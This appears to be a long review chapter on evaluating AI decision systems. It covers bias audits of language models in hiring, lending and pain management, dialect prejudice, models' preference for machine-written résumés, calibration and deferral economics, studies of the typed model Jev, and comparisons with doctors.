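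In the most recent test, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They planned 36 comparisons between White names and other groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests, and no difference remained significant. Shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which is within chance. The clearest effect was the familiar advantage of being listed first, which raised applicants by about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four.

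However, the prompts were minimal and the models mostly answered without reasoning, so the result doesn't show whether adding company details like those in Karvonen and Marks's study would bring the gaps back in 2026 models.

### Why the audits disagree

Other studies found the opposite bias. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), Wilson and Caliskan reported in 2024 that résumé retrieval systems built on language models reproduced many of the race and gender disparities of older hiring software. A retrieval system ranks résumés by how well they match a job description and never answers a question about whether to hire someone, so training that makes chatbots careful with such questions may have little effect on it.

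That training is the leading explanation for the gaps in favour of women and minorities. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that human raters may have preferred answers that favoured these groups, or that models overgeneralised from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Gao and colleagues found that models that favoured Black names more strongly also tended to favour women more strongly, as expected if the same training caused both. None of these studies retrained a model to test the idea.

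A model's age can't fully explain which group it favours. GPT-3.5 favoured minority applicants in the Texas study and White names in the study by Gao and colleagues. The two studies used different versions of the model, but they also gave it different tasks. In the Texas study it summarised a long file and then scored it, while in the study by Gao and colleagues it answered yes or no to a short profile.

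The direction of bias can even reverse within one study, depending on whether models compare people or judge them one at a time. Vohra and Ravikiran cite Nghiem and colleagues (2024), who found that models favoured some groups when comparing job candidates but penalised them when setting salaries individually. They also cite Lukk (2026), who found that models deciding on charitable aid favoured minority claimants in individual ratings but penalised some of them in side-by-side rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, lending or triage, but they let models declare ties, whereas the earlier audits forced a strict order.

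Allowing ties exposed a weakness in the side-by-side format. When four candidates had the same file but different names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the files differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of special care about race. The models also described 89% of the hobby comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. Showing identical files together therefore reveals almost nothing about how a model would rank real applicants, whose files always differ.

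*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with copies that had no name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had none. An audit that compares only the named groups with each other could miss this penalty.

### Judging people by their dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) signalled a person's background through dialect instead of a name. They gave tweets in African American English, and matching tweets in standard American English, to 12 versions of five language models without mentioning race. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They asked the models to predict something about the writer, such as a job or a character trait.

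The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than writers of standard English. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

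The study's setting is artificial, since no court would decide a case on one tweet, and the newest model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4. But the artificial setting helps isolate the effect of language. The researchers also found evidence that a general bias against dialects or non-standard English does not explain the results.

They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3 favoured words such as "aggressive", while GPT-3.5 favoured words such as "brilliant". The associations with the dialect did not clearly improve. This could explain how models can favour Black names and still penalise Black speech, since people who rate answers will notice an insult to a named group more easily than a lower opinion of someone's grammar. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in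 Pain Management?*, report a compatible result from Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped.

### Patients in pain

Doctors have no objective measure of pain, which leaves room for prejudice. Young and Matthews cite evidence that American doctors undertreat pain in minority patients. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

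Earlier medical audits of language models conflict. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain differently depending on the patients' race and gender. An audit of emergency triage that checked decisions against patients' outcomes found harmful changes linked to homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use, but not to race. In Young and Matthews's own triage audit, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model.

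Those last figures are hard to interpret without a baseline for random variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rerunning an unchanged prompt altered 2.5% to 23.7% of clinical decisions across six models. In their pain study, Young and Matthews therefore measured this variation and used the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, for both prompts in each comparison.

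They tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons between a White man and another patient was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Average pain ratings were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that were significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

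The evidence on opioids is weaker. The smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so it could have missed one as large as the 11-point gap between men and women in the emergency department. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. The commercial models date from 2025, so the results may not apply to the newest ones.

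### A preference for machine-written text

Applicants increasingly use language models to write the résumés that other models then read. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each one, based on the rest of the résumé. They then gave a model two summaries of the same career, one of which it had written, and asked it to pick the stronger.

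The researchers define the bias as the probability of a model choosing its own text minus the probability of it choosing the alternative, after adjusting for writing quality. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% in major models when the alternative was a human summary. At 82%, a model would pick its own summary in 91% of otherwise comparable pairs.

"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for part of this effect. GPT-4o had one of the strongest biases against human writing but did not consistently prefer its own summaries to those of other models, which looks like a general preference for machine-written prose. DeepSeek-V3, however, did favour its own work over that of other models, by 69% against Llama 3.3 and 28% against GPT-4o.

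In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote theirs themselves. A 10% chance would rise to between 12% and 16%. The real advantage may be smaller, because the models in the experiment compared only the résumé summaries, typically about 50 words long, while an employer's system would also read the work history.

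An audit that swaps names would miss the bias against human writing, because both versions of the résumé have the same style. Xu and colleagues reduced this bias by 17% to 63% with two remedies. In one, they told the model to ignore who or what had written the text, and in the other, they took a majority vote that included smaller models, which are worse at recognising their own writing.

### Instructions, blind résumés and internal edits

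Telling a model not to discriminate is the simplest remedy for social bias, and it worked well in the 70 scenarios. Tamkin and colleagues told Claude 2.0 that discrimination was illegal, or asked it to decide as if it had never seen the person's characteristics. Both instructions cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 54%. The new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the originals, so the model was not simply giving everyone the same answer.

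The same approach failed elsewhere. Adding EEOC guidance to the Texas prompts left GPT-3.5's preferences largely intact. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, which all worked in simple prompts, but gaps reached 15 points for some combinations of instruction, model and company details. Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and the model never mentioned either in its reasoning.

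Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications had little effect on the gaps between groups. Models could still infer race and gender accurately from what remained. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports a similar problem with 620 artificial résumés. Even with the listed languages held constant, the remaining text revealed the applicant's ethnic and cultural background at an overall rate of 0.757. Karvonen and Marks found that membership of an alumni group at a historically Black university was enough to produce a gap.

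Their own remedy edits the model's internal state along the average difference between groups, the same kind of direction that Tripathy and Buckmann used in the mortgage study. For every applicant, the edit moves the state to the midpoint along that direction:

new state = old state − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If the average position is 4 for White applicants and 2 for Black applicants, the edit moves everyone to 3 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers used the simple scenarios from the Anthropic study to find the directions, then applied them to real résumés. Gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1, including when a university was the only clue to race.

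This is the strongest result for any of the three remedies, but the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It also covered only Black and White applicants and two genders. As with other internal edits, customers of closed models would have to rely on the developer to make the edit.

### Which standard of fairness to apply

Paired audits measure fairness as identical treatment. By this standard, a gap in favour of Black applicants is as much a failure as one in favour of White applicants, and Gao and colleagues take this view. Tamkin and colleagues leave open whether developers should correct a bias in favour of historically disadvantaged groups, because people disagree about affirmative action.

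Another standard asks for equal outcomes, meaning similar acceptance rates for each group. The two standards can conflict. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply to teach, and 50 of the White applicants and 40 of the Black applicants hold the required certificate. If a model accepts every certificate holder and rejects everyone else, names have no effect on its decisions, but it accepts 50% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The ratio of those rates is 0.8, the EEOC's warning threshold. To equalise them, the employer would have to accept ten Black applicants without certificates, reject ten White applicants with certificates, or do some of each.

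Supporters of identical treatment can say that this model did nothing wrong, but a paired audit checks only the detail that the auditor changed. As Gaebler and colleagues point out, a model that ignores names could still penalise a group through other parts of the application. Unequal acceptance rates are a reason to look for such a penalty and to ask whether the job needs the certificate. They do not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in their qualifications.

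Computer scientists use the term "equal opportunity" for a compromise that requires equal acceptance rates only among qualified applicants. The certificate example passes because every qualified person is accepted. Deciding who is qualified is difficult, though. If the test relies on past managers' ratings and those managers were prejudiced, a model that copies their prejudice will pass.

A more lenient standard requires only that the model be less biased than the people it would replace. Most recent models in the hiring audits would probably meet it for discrimination against Black applicants, but GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap exceeded the 1.6-point gap in the experiment with large firms. The comparison is rough because the humans and the model judged different applicants and had different acceptance rates. It also doesn't account for how people respond to the model's advice, and a recruiter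 may follow a biased recommendation.

Even a model that is fairer than the average recruiter could do more harm if many employers use it. Tamkin and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman's argument that one widely used system can turn an arbitrary bias into systematic exclusion. If ten recruiters each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, and they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is less than one in 100,000. If they all rely on one model that has the same error rate and gives each of them the same decision, the chance is 30%.

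## Calibration tests, and models built to return probabilities instead of text

A bank or hospital can limit the harm from a model's errors through deferral, which means passing doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model. The easiest way to identify those cases is to use the model's own confidence, and calibration tests measure how far to trust that confidence.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives a probability that each answer is right. An experimenter who knows the correct answers can group the model's answers by stated probability and count the right ones in each group.

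| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(20 × 0 + 30 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.105

This model is overconfident. Its average stated confidence is 83.5%, but only 73% of its answers are right.

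The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the model in the table scores 0.205. If it had stated 73% for every answer, it would have scored 0.197. If it had stated the true hit rate of each group (60%, 70% and 80%), it would have scored 0.191. Both alternatives have a calibration error of zero, but the second has a lower Brier score because it separates safer answers from riskier ones.

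The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an answer has a true probability *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't change the last term, so it scores best by stating p = q. Developers can therefore use the score in training as well as testing.

### Confidence stated by general language models

An operator can get a probability from a language model by asking it to write one, or by reading the probabilities it assigns to the permitted answers, as in the mortgage study.

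The probabilities that language models write in their answers tend to be too high. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave 1,373 medical examination questions to GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, and had it write a probability for every option. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 97.3%, but 82.7% of them were right. When it gave its chosen answer a probability between 80% and 90%, it was right 41.1% of the time. It gave a probability of at least 90% to 180 of its 237 wrong answers.

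The stated probabilities were still useful for ranking answers. Of the 53% of answers with the highest stated probabilities, 94.2% were right. A hospital could therefore use the probabilities to decide which answers to check first, but it would have to measure for itself how often the answers are right.

Written probabilities are also coarse. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) collected 960 of them from Qwen3.8-27B, an open Alibaba model, and found only eight distinct values. Seventy per cent were either 0.95 or 0.05, which leaves an operator little room to set a threshold.

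Reading the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted answers avoids this coarseness, but their calibration varies by model. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) read these probabilities for 279,925 multiple-choice answers. The calibration error was 0.063 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.208 for Google's smaller Gemma-4-E4B, which gave its answers an average probability of 93.6% but got 72.8% of them right.

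### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right, and acting on a wrong answer costs *L*. A review costs *c* and catches a share *r* of the errors. The average cost is then

without review: (1 − p) × L
with review: c + (1 − r) × (1 − p) × L

Subtracting one from the other shows that review is worth buying when

(1 − p) × r × L > c

The left side is the loss that the review prevents on average. Solving for *p* shows that the operator should send a case to review when *p* is below 1 − c/(rL).

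Suppose a wrong decision costs $500 and a review costs $20. If the reviewer catches every error, the threshold is 1 − 20/500 = 0.96. If she catches one error in five, it falls to 1 − 20/(500 × 0.2) = 0.80. The table applies both thresholds to 200 cases, 100 with a 70% chance of being right and 100 with a 90% chance.

| | No review | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
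| Cases reviewed | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Errors left standing | 40 | 0 | 34 |
| Total cost | $20,000 | $4,000 | $19,000 |

The poor reviewer misses 24 of the 30 errors in the cases she sees. She also never sees the ten errors in the safer cases, because reviewing one of those would cost $20 and prevent only $10 of loss on average. If she caught fewer than 4% of errors, no case would be worth sending to her. The share of errors that real reviewers catch is therefore as important as the model's calibration, and later experiments measure that share.

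The rule assumes that the reviewer never overturns a right answer. If the reviewer catches every error but also overturns 5% of right answers, and each wrongly overturned answer also costs $500, the threshold drops from 0.96 to about 0.91.

The rule also needs a well-calibrated *p*. If the reviewer catches half the errors, the threshold is 0.92, so the operator would accept, without review, every answer that the overconfident model in the first table rates at 95%. Only 80% of those answers are correct, and reviewing each one would cost $20 and prevent an average of $50 in losses.

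### Jev and its copies

Typed decision models are meant to supply the *p* in this rule. The caller describes a case and lists the possible answers, and the model returns a probability for each one without writing any text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces almost every part of the design to earlier work. Researchers had long read probabilities from answer tokens, and classifiers that decline uncertain cases are even older. Typed models mostly repackage these methods so that the caller can set new options with each request and ask many questions about a case at once.

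TypeSafe AI opened early access to its typed model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. It calls Jev a "System One" model, after Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking, and describes it as "neither small nor an LLM". Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds.

Jev answers three types of question. For a Choice question, it selects one of up to 255 options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. For a Score question, it places the case on a scale of two to ten described levels, such as the severity of the complaint. For a Noul question, which is a yes-or-no question, it gives the probability that the answer is yes.

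For Choice questions, Jev also returns a separate number called confidence, computed from the highest probability and the number of options *n*:

confidence = (n × highest probability − 1) / (n − 1)

With two options, a probability of 0.96 becomes a confidence of 0.92. An operator who applied the 0.96 probability threshold to the confidence would therefore send too many cases to review.

TypeSafe trains Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The method is meant to make the model's probabilities match observed frequencies, whereas chatbot training aims for text that people prefer. The company has not published the exact reward, the architecture or the training data, so outsiders cannot verify that Jev is not a language model or explain why it does well or badly. All studies of Jev date from the months after its release.

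Other developers quickly produced open imitations, and Tang and Zheng count at least 15 open systems with a similar interface. Many are ordinary language models whose output is restricted to the permitted answers. Some received extra training, including two that used the Brier score as part of the objective, and at least one received no extra training.

### Speed and cost, but no separate gain in accuracy

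Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared between 19 and 24 September, 27 of which evaluated a model. Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost. Most reported median response times were between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, and several studies found that its fees were tens to hundreds of times lower than those of leading language models. These savings depend on the surrounding system. In one network-management test, storing the answers to repeated requests reduced the median speed advantage to less than a millisecond.

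The papers do not show that the typed format itself improves accuracy. To show this, researchers would have to compare a typed model with an ordinary language model whose answer probabilities they read directly, and 21 of the 27 papers do not include this comparison. Yu and Yao made it using the same underlying model, data and amount of training, and both versions averaged 76.1% accuracy.

Jev often scored lower than stronger models on hard tests. It trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5.8 points on questions about contracts, and GPT-6 Astra by 14.6 points on a benchmark of difficult judgements about AI answers. Claims that Jev was as accurate as its rivals often came from tests on which nearly every strong model was close to perfect, such as one where Jev and its rivals each passed all 63 checks.

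Many of the papers used deferral, typically by accepting Jev's confident answers and sending the rest to a stronger model. In one judging test, this scored 92.5 at 57% of the fee for using the stronger model alone, which scored 93.1. Deferral can also save money without a typed model. Wu and Lim compared deferral from Jev and from a cheap language model, and on an outside benchmark the version with Jev cost more and was no more accurate.

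Deferring to another model also fails if both make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Jev made its most confident errors in grading tasks, other language models repeated the wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.04 in the deferral rule. A second model may still be worth using because it costs far less than $20 a case, but it would leave nearly all of these errors uncorrected.

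### How well Jev's probabilities match outcomes

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets, with tasks ranging from sorting customer requests to spotting unfair contract terms. The 346,009 requests cost $9.15. Jev scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B on 27 datasets and higher than Gemma-4-E4B on all 37.

Part of this lead may come from questions Jev had seen in training. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet on MMLU, a long-established exam benchmark, Jev got 94.3% right in subjects that need calculation and 91.3% in the others. Both open models did worse in the calculation subjects. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure to the questions the most plausible explanation but can't confirm it without the training data.

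Jev's calibration varied with the type of question.

| Calibration error | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice questions | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Single yes-or-no questions | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes-or-no questions per case | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

The last row includes a task with 28 yes-or-no questions about which emotions a text expresses. Jev answers each question separately, so it doesn't take into account that a text usually expresses only one or two emotions. Across all tasks of this kind, it gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the true answers were yes. Using higher thresholds for counting an answer as yes, chosen on separate examples, corrected much of the resulting error. On unfair contract terms, they raised the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75.

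Much of Jev's lead on Choice questions comes from a few very large datasets in many languages. When each of the 33 datasets with a Choice or Noul question counts equally, the average calibration error is 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen. Jev's error ranged from 0.003 on identifying languages to 0.279 on a set of emotion labels, so a buyer can't rely on a published average and has to measure calibration on the intended task.

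Jev's confidence was still a good guide to which answers to withhold. On banking queries with 77 possible categories, Jev was 79.7% accurate overall and 96.3% accurate on the half of the queries where its confidence was highest. Qwen was 94.5% accurate on its own highest-confidence half.

### The medical tests

The medical benchmark shows why good calibration does not always reduce the burden of deferral. The table compares each model's average probability for its chosen answers with the share of those answers that were right.

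| | Jev: stated | Jev: right | GPT-6 Sol: stated | GPT-6 Sol: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about research abstracts | 92.0% | 78.4% | 92.3% | 78.2% |
| Examination questions | 81.1% | 74.8% | 97.3% | 82.7% |
| Difficult diagnoses | 69.9% | 59.8% | 90.8% | 82.4% |

On the examination questions, Jev was much better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol, with a calibration error of 0.063 against 0.146. But the half of Jev's answers with the highest confidence was 93.9% correct, about the same as for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol's confidence scores were inflated, but it was more accurate overall and its scores ranked its answers well enough to make up for this. Calibration is most useful to an operator who has no local cases with known answers, because an operator who has them can find a suitable threshold for either model.

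No probability threshold would have made Jev reliable on the difficult diagnoses. The chance that Jev gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.645, where guessing would score 0.5. Jev gave a probability of at least 90% in only 17.3% of cases, and 75.9% of those answers were right. If each error cost $500, a hospital that trusted those probabilities would expect to lose an average of at most $50 on each of these cases, but would actually lose about $120.

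A model limited to fixed options can't invent an answer, but it can still confidently choose a meaningless option. The examination set included 100 questions about an organ that does not exist, and Jev chose "I don't know" for ten of them. Across all 162 questions where "I don't know" was correct, Jev chose it 10.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 8.6%. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho had not warned either model that some questions might be unanswerable, and earlier research found that such a warning helps considerably. They ran each test once and call their findings preliminary.

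### Whether the probabilities agree with each other

A model can be calibrated on each question and still contradict itself across related ones. If a lender asks whether an applicant's income is verified, and separately whether it is not verified, the two probabilities should add up to one. Li and colleagues tested this on 160 texts, each with exactly one of three labels. They asked whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and which of the three was right.

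Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to one, and they were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen3.8-27B was off by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first token. In the first-token readings, Qwen answered "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev's contradictions were mostly small, but they occurred where it was unsure, which is where deferral decisions tend to be close.

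Jev did worse with three alternatives. Its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, because it tended to overestimate the probability that any one label applied. The probability for a label also differed by 0.09 on average between the yes-or-no question and the Choice question. A difference that large could easily move a case across a review threshold, and TypeSafe advises against reusing a threshold from one question type for another.

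The name of an option can matter more than its definition. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which Sun and colleagues swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two written definitions. Jev's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart fell from 0.815 to 0.581, on the same scale as in the medical benchmark. A firm whose forms use "yes" to mean "reject" would benefit from testing neutral names.

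### The same options in a different order

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether typed models still choose the right answers when the options are reordered. It presented 1,700 graduate-level and legal examination questions with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders. As a baseline, it also presented each question eight times in the original order. The models tested were Jev 1.13 (the version in the other studies described here), the newer Jev 1.14, 12 open copies and six general language models.

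The table shows the share of initially right answers that became wrong at least once in eight runs.

| | Same order repeated | Order changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (two versions) | 8.8–9.2% | 27.0–27.8% |
| Open copies (12 models) | 0–1.3% | 23.2–64.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% |

The open copies are the clearest case of a model that is repeatable but not invariant. They almost never changed a right answer when the prompt stayed the same, but often did when only the order changed. GLM-5.3-Flash, a general model, often changed right answers in both cases, so most of the right answers it lost were lost to noise.

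Jev's accuracy stayed near 50% and varied by no more than about 1.5 points between option orders, because gains and losses cancelled out. When the researchers reversed the options for Jev 1.14, 113 right answers became wrong and 120 wrong answers became right. Gains and losses could also have cancelled out when Deußer and colleagues moved the options in MMLU's calculation questions and found that Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%.

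The other four general models kept more of their right answers than Jev did. On the 487 questions that Jev and all six general models had answered correctly at first, Jev lost about 15% of its right answers and GPT-6.1-sol lost 1.6%. The general models could reason a little before answering, which Jev cannot do, so the typed format may not have caused the difference.

Song and colleagues found that a vote across the eight orders improved Jev's accuracy only modestly. Because Jev returns probabilities, an operator can also average them across orders, which is the remedy for position bias described earlier. At Jev's price, the extra requests would cost little.

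### Testing Jev for human biases

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev 1.13 with the kinds of experiments that psychologists and economists use on people. They collected 41,500 responses. For most of the psychological tests, they used both the original problem and an adapted version, and presented the options in two orders.

| Test | Responses | Result |
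|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 4,500 | Right every time on all nine questions |
| Anchoring | 5,500 | Prison sentence shifts by about half a month with an irrelevant dice total |
| Conjunction | 1,000 | Original problem right 500 times, adapted version wrong 500 times |
| Framing | 2,000 | Certain option chosen in all but 15 responses |
| Sunk cost | 2,000 | Further investment refused every time |
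| Preference for removing a risk completely | 1,500 | Usually absent, but dependent on the order of options |
| Customer's name, race and gender | 25,000 | Average car price differs by about $20 at most between groups |

The pricing test was a paired audit in which Jev recommended opening prices for otherwise identical car buyers, using 125 names. The only racial difference clearly distinguishable from zero favoured Black customers over White customers by $12.30, and it appeared only when the prompt explicitly stated race and gender. The test covered one customer profile, a well-paid person in an affluent part of Chicago, so the result is weak evidence about loans or jobs.

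In the framing test, the wording changed Jev's probabilities but had little effect on its choices. In the original problem, describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability of the risky option by 34 percentage points on average. Jev's confidence in the certain option fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%, equivalent to its probability falling from about 95% to around 60%. With a review threshold of 0.80, software would act on the gain version automatically and send the loss version to a person, although Jev gave the same answer to both. In the adapted problem, the loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 points, so no fixed correction would remove the effect in both problems.

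The sunk-cost test showed a smaller shift of the same kind. Mentioning money already spent raised the probability of investing by 5 to 9 percentage points but never changed the answer.

Option order had its largest effect in the adapted test of whether Jev chooses to remove one risk completely or to prevent more harm overall. Jev chose the programme that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when that programme was listed second, and in 65.6% when it was listed first.

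In the anchoring test, researchers told Jev the total of two dice before asking it to choose a sentence of three to nine months for shoplifting. The average sentence rose from 6.25 months after a total of 3 to 6.55 months after a total of 9. In the human experiment that inspired the test, experienced legal professionals' sentences rose from 5.28 to 7.81 months, a shift about eight times as large. Jev's confidence never averaged above 18%, so a rule that defers low-confidence decisions to a person would have sent these cases to one anyway.

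Confidence offered no such protection in the conjunction test. As in the Linda problem, Jev had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original problem and incorrectly in all 500 responses to the adapted version. Its average confidence in the wrong answer was 94% in one order and 95% in the other, equivalent to a probability of 97% to 98%. In the earlier example, the threshold for review was 96% even with a reviewer who catches every error, so the average wrong answer would have gone through unchecked.

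Familiarity with the original problem is an obvious explanation for the failures, but Imperatrice and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Jev memorised it. The 500 identical failures also don't count as 500 separate pieces of evidence, because Jev tends to give the same answer to the same prompt.

The researchers therefore wrote 30 more conjunction problems, which varied in subject, wording and language, and collected another 15,000 responses. Jev was wrong in 54% of these responses. It was right every time on 11 problems and wrong every time on nine. On two others, it went from always wrong to always right when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

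## Comparisons with human professionals

A model that gets a fifth of its cases wrong may still be worth using if the people who now decide those cases get a third of them wrong. Testing the model alone can't show whether it makes fewer errors than people do, so researchers also give the same cases to doctors, judges, investors and forecasters.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining the same information. The clinical method relies on informal human judgement, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, as when a parole board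 reads a prisoner's file and forms an opinion. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation, as when a clerk adds up points for age and past convictions.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

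Formulas do well partly because they have no noise. They always weigh the facts the same way, while an expert may weigh them sensibly on average but differently from one day to the next. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 invented cases. The judges all chose a prison term in only three cases. In a fraud case where the average sentence was 8.5 years, the longest was life. Kahneman and colleagues also reported in 2016 that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.61.

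These results don't automatically carry over to language models. Statisticians fit a formula to recorded outcomes, while a language model learns mostly from text and can be noisy itself. It may combine facts better than a person, but that needs testing for each kind of decision.

### Choosing a fair comparison

A fair evaluation compares a model with the process it would replace or assist. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, patients often see a clinical officer who has a three-year diploma and no senior colleague to consult. If a clinic rejected every imperfect model, these patients would still face the errors that occur in their care now.

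The same rule can count against a model, because the existing process often includes second opinions, referrals and appeals. A study that leaves these out understates how well the human process performs.

### Doctors with and without GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. All the doctors could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases alone.

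In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would treat and manage patients in five cases, revealing the information in stages.

| | Diagnosis (2024) | Patient care (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Score without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Score with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted difference | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
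| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Change in time per case with GPT-4 | −82 seconds (−195 to 31) | +119 seconds (17 to 221) |

In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the doctors, yet access to it barely helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of this research, notes that the result rules out a large benefit from access but not a modest one. Doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations. GPT-4 alone also had the advantage of a prompt the researchers had refined.

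The 92% is uncertain because it comes from three attempts at each of six cases. The confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the doctors who worked without it runs from 2 to 30 percentage points.

In the patient-care trial, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The graders gave credit for correct points and deducted nothing for wrong ones, which favors long answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 access fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. They also assessed the answers for likelihood of harm and found little difference. With GPT-4, 4.2% of answers had a high likelihood of harm and 8.5% had a medium likelihood, compared with 2.9% and 11.4% without it.

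### Specialist cases and step-by-step diagnosis

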